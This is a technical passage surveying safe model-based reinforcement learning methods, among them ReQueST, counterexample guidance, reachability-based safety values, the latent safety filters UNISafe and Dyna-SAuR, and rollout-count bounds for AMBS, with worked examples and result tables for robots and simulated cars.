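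This result provides little evidence about learned dynamics, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the equation of motion by hand. They also set λ to 0, which let the search place the agent anywhere on the map in a single step, including inside the trap. A program that knew the true labels stood in for the person. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen questions can locate an unknown danger if the system can already represent every position where the danger might be. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories.

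The video game Car Racing was a more realistic test because the system had to learn a world model from images. Freely optimised trajectories were incomprehensible in this game, so each one had to start from a real state and follow the model's predictions. ReQueST outperformed the methods that collected feedback on real driving, and removing the search for trajectories with low predicted reward hurt its performance most. But the world model had been trained on random driving, during which the car could leave the road. Reddy and colleagues argue that this risk has to be taken only once, since the same model can be reused for many later tasks.

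In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the random driving with human exploration and the simulated answers with human feedback. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena where the agent would later have to collect apples without falling off the edge. Contractors then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the learned model and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was, with negative values for moments close to the edge. Some clips came from a search for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

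The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times during training even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer violations, and all of those during training were contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording containing a violation and repeated the whole procedure, including the human feedback, the agent's safety did not change significantly. This suggests more strongly than the navigation result does that an agent can learn to avoid a danger without any recorded accident.

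The earlier method took a great deal of human work for one small arena, and its search for informative clips is slow. In its successor, DROPJ, a person drives inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and may crash on purpose. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says which is better and whether safety is the reason (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*).

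The reason a person gives for preferring one clip changes how strongly the comparison affects the reward model. For clips with total predicted rewards R₀ and R₁, the model predicts that the person prefers the first with probability e^R₀/(e^R₀ + e^R₁). Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a target of 0.75 for an ordinary preference, which the model meets when R₀ exceeds R₁ by log 3, or about 1.1. A preference based on safety has a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the two totals further apart. In experiments with real users on Car Racing and a version with potholes and other cars, driving in the simulator took much less computation than the alternative ways of generating clips. Giving safety reasons could make the deployed agent safer, but sometimes reduce its performance or make it less safe in other ways.

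### Replaying recorded accidents

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) generate unsafe transitions for the agent to practice on without predicting any new states. They borrow the idea of a counterexample from model checking, the automated verification of systems against formal requirements. Here the requirement is a limit, such as 20%, on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and a counterexample is a small part of the environment model that is enough to violate it.

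The agent first learns in the real environment while a statistical test monitors how often it violates the requirement. If violations are too frequent, real exploration stops and an offline phase begins:

1. The system groups the visited states into boxes, making sure that every known unsafe state lies in a box labelled unsafe. It estimates the transition probabilities between boxes from the recorded frequencies.
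2. An optimisation program finds several small counterexamples in this coarse model.
3. The agent practises inside each one. The coarse model chooses the next box, and the system then picks a recorded transition that leads into it.
4. When a practice run reaches an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty, which also lowers the value of the actions that led there.

The agent then returns to the real environment. The offline phase makes the agent less likely to choose actions that have led to accidents, but never forbids any. In the table, the standard method is Q-learning for the first two environments and its neural-network version, DQN, for the others. Each result is an average of ten runs.

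| Environment | Safety rate, standard method | Safety rate with counterexamples | Reduction in violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 30% | 57% | 39% |
| Slippery frozen lake | 34% | 44% | 16% |
| Grid with continuous positions | 55% | 69% | 31% |
| Mars rover | 68% | 78% | 29% |

The violation rate fell by 29% on average. Ji and Filieri report an average reduction of 40.3%, but that figure is the average relative increase in the safety rate. Rewards were similar or slightly higher in three environments, but fell from 0.95 to 0.86 for the Mars rover.

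Because each practice step comes from a real record, the method cannot produce an impossible transition. It can still join records into a sequence that never happened, since two states in the same box may behave differently. Its main weakness is that the agent has to enter an unsafe state before the system can identify it as unsafe, so counterexamples help prevent repeated accidents but not the first of each kind.

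### Human labels and separate stores

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines human labels with a veto based on imagined rollouts. A person first labels transitions as catastrophic or not, and an ensemble of networks called the Blocker learns to predict these labels. Before each action during training, the system uses a learned dynamics model to simulate the agent's policy for up to ten steps. If the Blocker's estimated probability of a catastrophe exceeds a threshold at any step, a planner that uses the same model chooses a different action.

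Labelling took three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the harder ones. At about a tenth of a second per label, three hours is enough for roughly 108,000 transitions. To collect enough catastrophes in that time, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle and hid the negative rewards, so that it would not learn too soon to avoid crashing. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot it would cause the accidents the method is supposed to prevent.

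The comparison method, HIRL, had the same Blocker and planner but did not look ahead. When a moving disc could stop at once, both methods prevented nearly all catastrophes. When the disc needed several steps to brake, HIRL failed, while the look-ahead version still had almost no catastrophes. Xu and colleagues plot the results for all five tasks without giving totals, and report that the benefit depends on looking far enough ahead for the task.

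They also kept safe and unsafe transitions in separate stores and drew equal numbers from each. If 1% of transitions are unsafe, an ordinary batch of 512 contains about five of them, while an equally split batch contains 256. This counteracts catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. An agent trained without separate stores or a Blocker kept having accidents even after its performance levelled off.

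Equal sampling overrepresents unsafe transitions, so Xu and colleagues give each one less weight. A full correction leaves the average update unchanged, but every batch still contains unsafe transitions. HIRL had fewer catastrophes than the unprotected agent even on tasks where its vetoes came too late, which they attribute to the separate stores. But HIRL also had a Blocker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stores.

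Later systems have kept the idea in different forms. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy only on fresh experience, but trains its safety critic, backup policy and filter on a store that keeps old unsafe and near-unsafe transitions. The task policy produces fewer of these transitions as it becomes safer, so without this store the safety components would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Imagined failures for robots and cars

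Large world models now generate failures as video. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes Prophet, a model that produced realistic failures after fine-tuning on successful robot demonstrations alone. In some, the robot arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. Prophet could plausibly assemble such failures from successes because they combine ordinary movements in the wrong way. The evidence is a set of example rollouts, and none of the failures described involves breakage or injury.

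Even a realistic accident teaches the agent little if the agent never tries a safe alternative. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) demonstrates this with a driving model called ReCogDrive and 300 hazardous scenes, which were made by inserting obstacles into recorded images rather than by a dynamics model. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of trajectories for each scene and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If they all earn the same reward, perhaps because they all hit the obstacle, the agent learns nothing from that scene.

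With 32 trajectories per group, only 26% of the groups gave any learning signal, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe trajectory. *ReactBench-AD* therefore constructed suitable trajectories for the hazardous scenes and trained the model to imitate them. Imagined accidents can show an agent what to avoid, but the agent may also need examples of what to do instead.

### What the model has to be given

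None of these methods learns about danger from nothing. Each needs a rule, labels or real accidents, and usually more than one of these.

| Method | Information about danger | Real violations in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| SMBPO (Thomas and colleagues) | A rule that identifies violations | Yes |
| ReQueST, navigation (Reddy and colleagues) | Correct labels for any position, and a handwritten equation of motion | None |
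| ReQueST, Car Racing (Reddy and colleagues) | Correct labels for imagined driving | Possible, from random driving |
| ReQueST, 3D arena (Rahtz and colleagues) | Human ratings of imagined clips | Contractors' mistakes, or none in the filtered version |
| DROPJ (Kazantzidis and colleagues) | Human preferences and safety reasons | Depends on the recordings |
| Counterexample guidance (Ji and Filieri) | A label when the agent enters an unsafe state | Yes |
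| *Look Before You Leap* (Xu and colleagues) | Three to five hours of human labels | Yes, deliberately collected |

A learned dynamics model can use its training data and any built-in physics to generate accidents that have never happened, such as a crash predicted from data on ordinary braking. But it cannot predict how a car will skid on ice if its data contain only dry roads and nobody has built in the physics of ice. Longer rollouts and a better search for danger do not help, because they only explore the same model more thoroughly.

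Mistakes in the imagined data can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates, as Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. If the model wrongly predicts that a route is safe, the agent may take it and have an accident, which at least provides data to correct the model. But if the model wrongly predicts an accident, the agent learns to avoid the route and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

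Many recent systems still include real failures in the data for this reason. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the world models for all the safety filters used for comparison were trained on recordings of both successes and failures. The filtered experiment by Rahtz and colleagues needed no recorded falls because the edge was visible in advance. Contractors could rate an approach to the edge as bad, and the agent learned to turn back before reaching situations missing from the model's training data.

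Some dangers give no warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where opening the gripper slightly turns a safe state into an unsafe one. They suggest training the model on plastic cups, in the hope that it will generalise. The robot could learn how a cup falls from the plastic ones, but a person or a rule would still have to specify that porcelain breaks.

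## Training the safety layer itself inside the learned model

AMBS simulates hundreds of rollouts for every decision, which may be too slow for a moving robot. A designer can move most of this work to training by using rollouts in the learned dynamics model to train a safety value. This number estimates how close the agent will come to a violation even if it acts as safely as possible. At run time, the safety layer only has to compute it for the proposed action.

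### A value for the worst moment

Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin of state s, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest wall. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin on the path ahead if the agent acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. If V(s) is negative, the state is already unsafe or irrecoverable.

In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the safety value is −1 after accelerating, 2 after coasting and 5 after braking. A safety layer that had learned these values could veto the acceleration without simulating anything. A safety critic trained on a reckless policy would give different values, because such a policy can crash from a state where braking would still work.

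Control theorists call this kind of analysis Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. When they know the dynamics, they can compute V on a grid of states. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million points, and one with 17 needs 10³⁴.

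Reinforcement learning copes better with many variables, but its standard form adds up rewards, and a good total can hide an accident. The safety value instead satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst moment is either now or later, so V(s) is the smaller of the two margins.

This equation can have many solutions. Suppose a parked car has a margin of 1 and stays where it is. The equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which holds for every number up to 1. If learning starts from an estimate of −5, no update will ever correct it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discounted version:

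V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}.

For the parked car, the only solution is now 1. With γ = 0.9, an update changes the estimate of −5 to −4.4, and each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error. This shrinking of errors is called contraction. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that contraction guarantees convergence to the one correct solution for temporal-difference learning, the common method of updating a state's value from the estimated value of the next state.

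### The equation on a three-state chain

Suppose a car without brakes rolls from state A to B and then to C, where it hits a wall and stays. The margins are 2, 1 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted equation gives

V(C) = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1,
V(B) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −1} = −0.8,
V(A) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × min{2, −0.8} = −0.52.

All three values are correctly negative, because the car cannot avoid the wall from any of these states. If the margins were ordinary rewards and the episode ended at the collision, the return from A would be 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−1) = 2.09, because the two safe steps would outweigh the crash.

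If the car has brakes and can stop in B, the equation uses the better of the two actions, which raises V(B) to 1 and V(A) to 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1.

Discounting distorts these numbers. Without it, A would have a value of −1 when the car has no brakes and 1 when it does. The distortion can even change the sign. With γ = 0.5 and no brakes, V(B) is 0 and V(A) is 1, so A looks safe two steps before a certain collision. More generally, if every state before a collision has a margin of 1 and the collision has a margin of −1, the value k steps before the collision is

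1 − 2γᵏ.

This is negative only while γᵏ is above one half. An unavoidable collision therefore shows up at most 4 steps ahead with γ = 0.85, 68 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, and about 6,900 steps ahead with γ = 0.9999. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the discounted equation approaches the original one as γ approaches 1. But learning also slows, because each update removes less of the error. Seo and colleagues start training their robot-arm filters with γ at 0.85 and raise it to 0.9999.

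El-Hajj and colleagues avoid the change of sign by discounting each margin according to when it occurs. In discrete time, their approach corresponds to V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γ max_a V(s′)}. Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the value of A without brakes stays negative, at −0.81 with γ = 0.9 and −0.25 with γ = 0.5. However, every state from which the agent can stay safe forever gets a value of 0, because its discounted margins shrink towards zero over time. The value then shows whether the agent can stay safe, but not by how much. *Contract2Reach* (2026) obtains contraction without a discount, from the way it divides time and space into steps.

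### Latent safety filters

A robot that relies only on cameras has no formula for its safety margin. In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed learning such a robot's safety value inside a world model, over compressed states. This is called a latent safety filter. Its rollouts start from compressed recorded images, and a violation classifier provides the margin ℓ. Training produces the safety value and a backup policy that picks the action with the highest value.

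At run time, the filter predicts the compressed state z′ that would follow the task policy's action. If V(z′) is above a small threshold δ, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. Because V(z′) describes what the backup policy can achieve from z′, the check evaluates the same policy that supplies the replacement action, which AMBS does not ensure.

The value can only be as good as the compressed state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can tell two situations apart only if the compression keeps them distinct. It lists three places where safety labels can enter: a classifier added to a finished world model, the world model's training loss, or a separate network that compresses images for safety alone.

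The world model can also mispredict the result of an action. In the earlier toy example, a simulated car that enters a region missing from the training data jumps to a safe place. Training makes such errors more harmful because it steers the backup policy toward actions with good predicted outcomes, including dangerous actions that the model wrongly predicts will lead to safety.

### UNISafe: counting uncertain transitions as failures

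UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues developed, treats a transition as a failure if the world model is too uncertain about it. It adds the uncertainty u of the latest transition to the compressed state z and uses the margin

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

Here ε is the threshold calibrated with conformal prediction, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even when the classifier scores the state as perfectly safe.

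The Bellman equation then propagates this negative margin to earlier states, just as it does for a collision. The filter therefore intervenes while the robot can still avoid unfamiliar situations. An alarm that only measured uncertainty would go off at the edge of the unfamiliar region and would not provide a way to return to familiar states.

In practice, the filter vetoes a proposed action if the action's uncertainty is above ε or if the safety value of the predicted next state is at or below δ. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot and asks for human help if the backup action is too uncertain. In examples from the Jenga task, a new colour for the target block did not stop the robot, but larger changes to the scene did. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for a tabletop robot arm, but not for a car on a motorway.

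Predicting the next compressed state and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

### UNISafe on a simulated car

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter but without uncertainty. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 trajectories from a controller that used the exact safety values and never entered an irrecoverable state, plus 50 random trajectories, some of which hit the obstacle.

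LatentSafe judged 30% of the unsafe and irrecoverable states to be safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. The two backup policies still performed similarly on average, keeping the car safe 98% and 97% of the time from about 10,000 safe starting states. But in the 181 hardest cases, where the car started out heading towards the obstacle, LatentSafe's policy succeeded 63% of the time and UNISafe's 82%.

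Another test varied the number of random trajectories. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states judged safe and the share of unsafe and irrecoverable states judged unsafe.

| Random trajectories | Failures in the data | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
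| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

LatentSafe did no better than chance without recorded failures, but with 500 random trajectories it was as accurate as the uncertainty-aware filter. Using uncertainty thus compensated for missing failure data, and it gave no further benefit once the data included enough crashes.

### UNISafe on robot arms

In the simulated block-pulling task described earlier, UNISafe cut the task policy's failure rate from 41% to 20%. The rate was 30% with LatentSafe and 28% with a filter trained only on successful attempts. Seo and colleagues trained the filters using 3,000 recorded attempts and tested them from 1,000 random starting positions.

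Seo and colleagues also tried two methods from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. Both lower the value of actions that are rare in the data. One led to failures in 33% of attempts and the other in 41%, no better than having no filter. They explain that lowering the values also shifts the point at which V crosses zero, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

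UNISafe does not depend on a particular task policy, so Seo and colleagues combined it with three. The first used DreamerV3 to learn by trial and error, the second imitated 200 safe demonstrations, and the third used LOMPO to learn from a fixed dataset with a penalty for uncertain transitions. The varied blocks in the table differed in size, weight and friction.

| Task policy | Blocks | Failures, no filter | Failures, LatentSafe | Failures, UNISafe | Successes, no filter | Successes, UNISafe |
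|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 58% | 72% |
| Imitation | Standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 52% | 57% |
| LOMPO | Standard | 63% | – | 26% | 36% | 41% |
| DreamerV3 | Varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 48% | 64% |
| Imitation | Varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 17% | 38% |
| LOMPO | Varied | 95% | – | 36% | 5% | 41% |

UNISafe reduced failures and increased successes in all six cases. The imitation policy failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter, so a safety layer with an overconfident model can do harm. Adding an uncertainty penalty to the task policy's own reward, as LOMPO does, was a poor substitute for a separate filter.

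UNISafe's failure rates of 15% to 36% would still be unacceptable for a robot that could injure someone. The filter also replaced 22% to 60% of actions, which caused some attempts to run out of time. With the imitation policy and standard blocks, 28% of attempts timed out, compared with 4% without a filter.

The Jenga experiment used a real Franka arm and two cameras. A person operated the arm by remote control while UNISafe corrected risky movements. To get comparable numbers, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower fell in 41 replays (82%) with LatentSafe and 4 (8%) with UNISafe, despite LatentSafe having a stricter threshold to compensate for its inflated safety values.

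The difference is large, but all 50 sequences were dangerous, so the test measured only missed danger, not false vetoes. The sequences were also recordings, which cannot adapt to the filter's corrections as a person or a task policy would. The blocks always stood in nearly the same arrangement, and Seo and colleagues do not expect the filter to work reliably on a different tower, although it can recognise one as unfamiliar. They add that their Bellman equation averages over random outcomes, so the filter does not guard against unlucky ones.

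### Learning the filter while the agent explores

UNISafe learns from a fixed dataset, but an agent that is still exploring keeps producing new data, so its safety layer must keep learning. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) presented an early method for this setting, DRPO, in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*. DRPO trains the task policy, the safety value and a backup policy on rollouts from an ensemble of learned models, while the resulting filter screens the actions the agent takes to collect real data.

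Members of the ensemble predict different futures, so DRPO learns a distribution of safety values for each action, which it assumes is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the sign convention used here, an action passes if μ − kσ is at least zero. If μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, the result is 0.1 with k = 1 and the action passes, but with k = 2 it is −0.1 and the filter vetoes the action. If the Gaussian is accurate, an action that passes with k = 2 has at least a 97.7% probability of staying safe.

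During training, DRPO replaces a vetoed action with the backup policy's action. During evaluation, it tries mixtures of the two actions in steps of 10% and executes the mixture that passes the check and is closest to the proposed action. This loses less reward than switching completely to the backup action.

Yu and colleagues tested DRPO on a cart with a pole, a drone and two navigation tasks, with five runs each. In every task, it had fewer violations during training than all seven comparison methods, including SMBPO, the method of Thomas and colleagues that penalises imagined violations, and its returns were comparable. Its weakness is that σ also comes from a network trained on rollouts. Where the model has little data, σ may be wrong too, and DRPO has no separate rule for keeping the agent away from those states.

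### Dyna-SAuR: a filter policy that outputs a half-space

Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, trains the safety layer as a separate policy. In each state, this filter policy outputs a half-space of allowed actions, meaning all actions on one side of a flat boundary. The safety layer then executes the allowed action nearest to the one the agent proposed.

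Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1. The filter policy's output is a vector u with as many components as the action and a length of at most 1. Two formulas turn u into a half-space:

w = u/‖u‖,
b = (2‖u‖ − 1) · ‖w‖₁,

and an action a is allowed if wᵀa ≥ b. Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components of w. The direction of u determines which actions the filter prefers, and its length determines how many it forbids.

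For example, a cart might have one action, a push to the left (negative) or right (positive). If u = −0.75, then w = −1 and b = (1.5 − 1) × 1 = 0.5. The condition −a ≥ 0.5 permits only actions of −0.5 or below, so the cart must push left at half strength or more. The filter changes a proposed action of 0.2 to −0.5 and leaves −0.8 unchanged. With u = −0.25, it would permit every action up to 0.5.

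The two-component vector u = (0.45, 0.6) has length 0.75 and gives the condition 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ ≥ 0.7. If the agent proposes (0, 0), the nearest allowed action is (0.42, 0.56).

In DH-RL, an earlier method, the filter policy outputs w and b directly. Many different outputs describe the same half-space, because multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. The boundary can also lie entirely outside the range of possible actions, so that the filter allows either all of them or none. Dyna-SAuR's formulas prevent both problems, and at least one action is always available.

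The correction resembles that of Dalal and colleagues, but their boundary comes from a one-step prediction. Dyna-SAuR's filter policy learns from long rollouts, so it can make a robot brake well before it reaches an obstacle. But a half-space cannot allow two separate groups of actions and forbid those between them. If a car facing a post could safely swerve left or right but not go straight, the filter would have to forbid one of the swerves. The theory behind the half-space also assumes that the action has a linear effect on how the state changes.

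### The reward for staying safe and certain

The filter policy trains only in the model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and within the sufficiently certain set, where the model's uncertainty is low enough. If a step is unsafe or leaves that set, the rollout ends with a reward of −1/(1 − γ) in either case, which is −100 for γ = 0.99.

A rollout that lasts T steps has the return

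(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this ranges from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for a rollout that never fails. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives 1 − 2γᵀ, which is also the expression for the discounted safety value on a path with margins of 1 and −1. Dyna-SAuR thus gets a very similar quantity from an ordinary sum of rewards, so it can use standard learning algorithms.

The value also gives a bound on the time to failure. Let q be the filter policy's expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it lies between −1 and 1. Then

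expected time to failure ≥ log((1 − q)/2) / log γ.

For q = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this is log 0.05 / log 0.99, or about 298 steps. It is a lower bound because postponing a failure adds less and less to the return, so rollouts that fail early lower the average return more than long ones can raise it.

A long average time to failure does not rule out early failures. A value of 0.9 would also result if about 14% of rollouts failed at step 100 and the others never failed. The bound also assumes that the filter policy's value estimate is accurate. It counts failures in the model, which include leaving the region where the model is certain, even if nothing bad would have happened.

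A filter could earn the full reward by forbidding almost everything. Dyna-SAuR discourages this by subtracting a small multiple of ‖u‖ from the value the filter policy maximises, so the policy favours the least restrictive of the half-spaces that are about equally safe.

### Where the rollouts start

The filter has to work with any task policy, including an untrained one. In half of the rollouts, the proposed actions come from the latest task policy with some added noise. In the other half, they are pure noise that changes slowly enough to push the robot in one direction for a while.

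Even so, the model cannot generate enough rollouts to cover every state well. Dyna-SAuR concentrates them where mistakes by the filter would matter most.

| Starting state of the rollout | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start of the task | 5% | 10% |
| Shortly before an earlier failure | 30% | 45% |
| On an earlier rollout with a high return | 65% | 45% |

For CartPole, a cart with a pole balanced on top, the pre-failure states come from 10 to 50 steps before the rollout failed. For Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the range is 20 to 100 steps. The aim is to start close to danger but early enough for the filter to prevent the failure. The high-return states give the filter policy practice in leaving good actions alone, since an unnecessary veto there would lose the agent the most reward.

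### The training cycle

Training starts with a set of recorded transitions and repeats the following steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to all the real data. This also determines where the model is sufficiently certain.
2. Train a new filter policy in the model, until the average length of its test rollouts stops increasing.
3. Train a new task policy behind this filter, using model rollouts and 40,000 steps in the real environment. A penalty for each correction teaches the policy to propose allowed actions.
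4. Add the real transitions to the data and return to step 1.

Each round trains both policies from scratch so that they don't retain behavior learned from an earlier, less accurate model. The agent collects data up to the edge of the region where the model's uncertainty is low, which reduces uncertainty slightly beyond that edge. The region grows, and the next filter can be less strict.

The cycle is safe only if the model is accurate wherever it is certain. In one CartPole run, the developers compared the first five models with the true dynamics on two slices through the state space. Every tested state and action in the certain region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The models were also accurate well outside that region, so the filter was more cautious than necessary. This supports the method for a smooth system with four state variables. The developers report no such check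 for Walker, whose feet make and break contact with the ground.

### Results on CartPole and Walker

In this version of CartPole, the cart has to reach a goal 0.7 units from the end of its track. It must not run off the track or let the pole tilt more than about 24 degrees. Rushing to the goal earns more reward but leaves little room to stop.

Walker has 17 state variables and six action components. It has to walk forward while keeping its height between 0.8 and 1.2 and its torso within about 52 degrees of upright. Once the robot is in the air, no action can change how high it rises, so the filter has to limit the jump before the feet leave the ground.

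The developers compared Dyna-SAuR with three methods, using ten runs of each:

- PPO-Lagrangian, which has no filter.
- DH-RL, which learns its filter by interacting with the environment instead of a learned model.
- Infoprop-Dyna, which uses the same kind of model as Dyna-SAuR but has no safety mechanism.

On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than any other method. On CartPole, it had at most one failure per run. Its return was the highest of the three safety methods on CartPole and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return on both tasks, so the gain in safety came with a lower return.

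As an engineer would expect, the final CartPole filter allows nearly every push when the pole is upright and moving slowly, and fewer as the tilt and speed increase.

The developers also removed one part of the method at a time.

| Change | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Filter policy outputs w and b directly | No reliable filter with high returns | Most failures and lowest return |
| No penalty on ‖u‖ | Still safe, but lower return | More failures, lower return |
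| Rollouts start only from normal starting states | More failures, slightly lower return | More failures, lower return |

The representation of the half-space mattered most on both tasks. Changing the filter's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference on CartPole.

### The initial data and the slow expansion on Walker

These failure counts leave out the initial dataset, which Dyna-SAuR needs to train its first filter and which was collected without safety constraints. For CartPole, 30,000 steps were enough. They came from a simple balancing controller, with noise added to its actions and every second action replaced by a random one. Walker needed 4 million steps from a partly trained walking agent, as much real data as 100 rounds of the training cycle would produce.

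The comparison between methods is still reasonably fair, because Infoprop-Dyna received the same data and the other two methods got an equal number of practice steps before the count began. But the result does not show that a robot could learn to walk from scratch with almost no falls. A robot acting 50 times a second would need about 22 hours to collect 4 million steps, and random actions would make many of those hours risky. The developers note that logs from any existing controller could replace this phase. The logs would need varied actions, because a cautious controller that always responds the same way leaves the model uncertain about everything else.

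The need for variety explains the difference between the tasks. The filter can allow a half-space of actions only once the model's uncertainty is low throughout it. That half-space is a range of pushes along a single line in CartPole, but in Walker it is half of a six-dimensional space, and uncertainty must be low across it in every state where the filter is to be permissive.

The same problem seems to slow the growth of the certain region. On CartPole, the region expanded from the area around the balanced position to the distant goal, and returns rose from round to round. On Walker, the robot learned a gait absent from the initial data, but the region grew less and the return soon levelled off. The developers conclude that Dyna-SAuR does not yet expand the region efficiently in high-dimensional spaces, and they suggest choosing actions specifically to reduce the model's uncertainty.

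Computing time is a further constraint. Training one filter on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor takes about 40 minutes for CartPole and 7 hours for Walker. A complete Walker run takes about 24 hours, enough time to train only about three filters. Reusing the previous round's policies instead of starting from scratch could shorten training, and the developers list this as future work.

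## What can be proved about these safety layers

A proof can cover runs that no experiment has tested, but only while its assumptions hold. When a safety layer uses a learned dynamics model, the most important assumption is a limit on the model's error. The guarantees differ in how they state this limit and in whether an engineer could confirm that a real model meets it.

### How many rollouts AMBS needs

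AMBS's estimate of an action's risk can be wrong because of sampling error or model error, which Goodall and Belardinelli bound separately.

Suppose first that the rollouts come from the true dynamics. Let μ be the real probability that the agent stays safe for the next n steps, and μ̃ the share of m rollouts that stay safe. Each rollout is an independent trial that succeeds with probability μ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of such trials strays from its expected value, then gives

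P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for m gives

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This formula does not depend on the number of states or the horizon, so an Atari game needs no more rollouts than a small grid. However, halving ε quadruples m.

AMBS uses m = 512 and ε = 0.09, which gives δ of about 0.0005. If the rollouts used the true dynamics, at most one estimate in 2,000 would be off by more than nine percentage points. An action passes if at most 5 of the 512 rollouts are unsafe. The estimated probability of staying safe is then at least 99%, so if it is within nine points of the true probability, the true probability is at least the required 90%.

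### How accurate the model must be

Rollouts in a learned model estimate the probability of staying safe in the model, which may differ from μ. The second theorem therefore divides ε into two halves, one for the model's error and one for sampling. Replacing ε with ε/2 in the formula above gives

m ≥ 2 log(2/δ) / ε².

With 512 rollouts, δ rises from 0.0005 to 0.25. Goodall and Belardinelli list δ = 0.01 as a setting, which requires 1,309 rollouts under this formula. They justify using 512 with a one-sided bound, which covers only overestimates of safety, but don't write out the bound. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives δ = 0.13 for 512 rollouts.

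The model's half of the error depends on the accuracy of its one-step predictions. The theorem measures this accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most α in every state, the differences add up to at most αt after t steps, and the proof relies on this bound. The 2023 theorem allows α = ε/n, which is 0.003 for AMBS's 30-step horizon.

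This allowance is twice as large as it should be. If a car has a 0.3% chance of crashing at each step and the model predicts no crashes, the real risk over 30 steps is 8.6% and the model's estimate is zero. The proof allows an error of only 4.5 percentage points. In their 2024 paper on continuous environments, Goodall and Belardinelli measure the model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence and limit it to ε²/(2n²). By Pinsker's inequality, which relates the two measures, the total variation distance is then at most ε/(2n), or 0.0015, which keeps the total error over 30 steps within 4.5 points.

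Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for rare events, so an exact calculation for AMBS's rule is more informative. If an action has a real risk of 10% and the model understates it by 4.5 points, the predicted risk is 5.5%. The chance that the action passes, with at most 5 unsafe rollouts in 512, is then less than one in ten million. With an error of 0.003 per step, the model could predict a risk of 1.5% for the same action, which would then pass about 22% of the time. The result depends far more on the model than on sampling. If the predicted risk were below 1%, extra rollouts would make the mistaken approval more likely.

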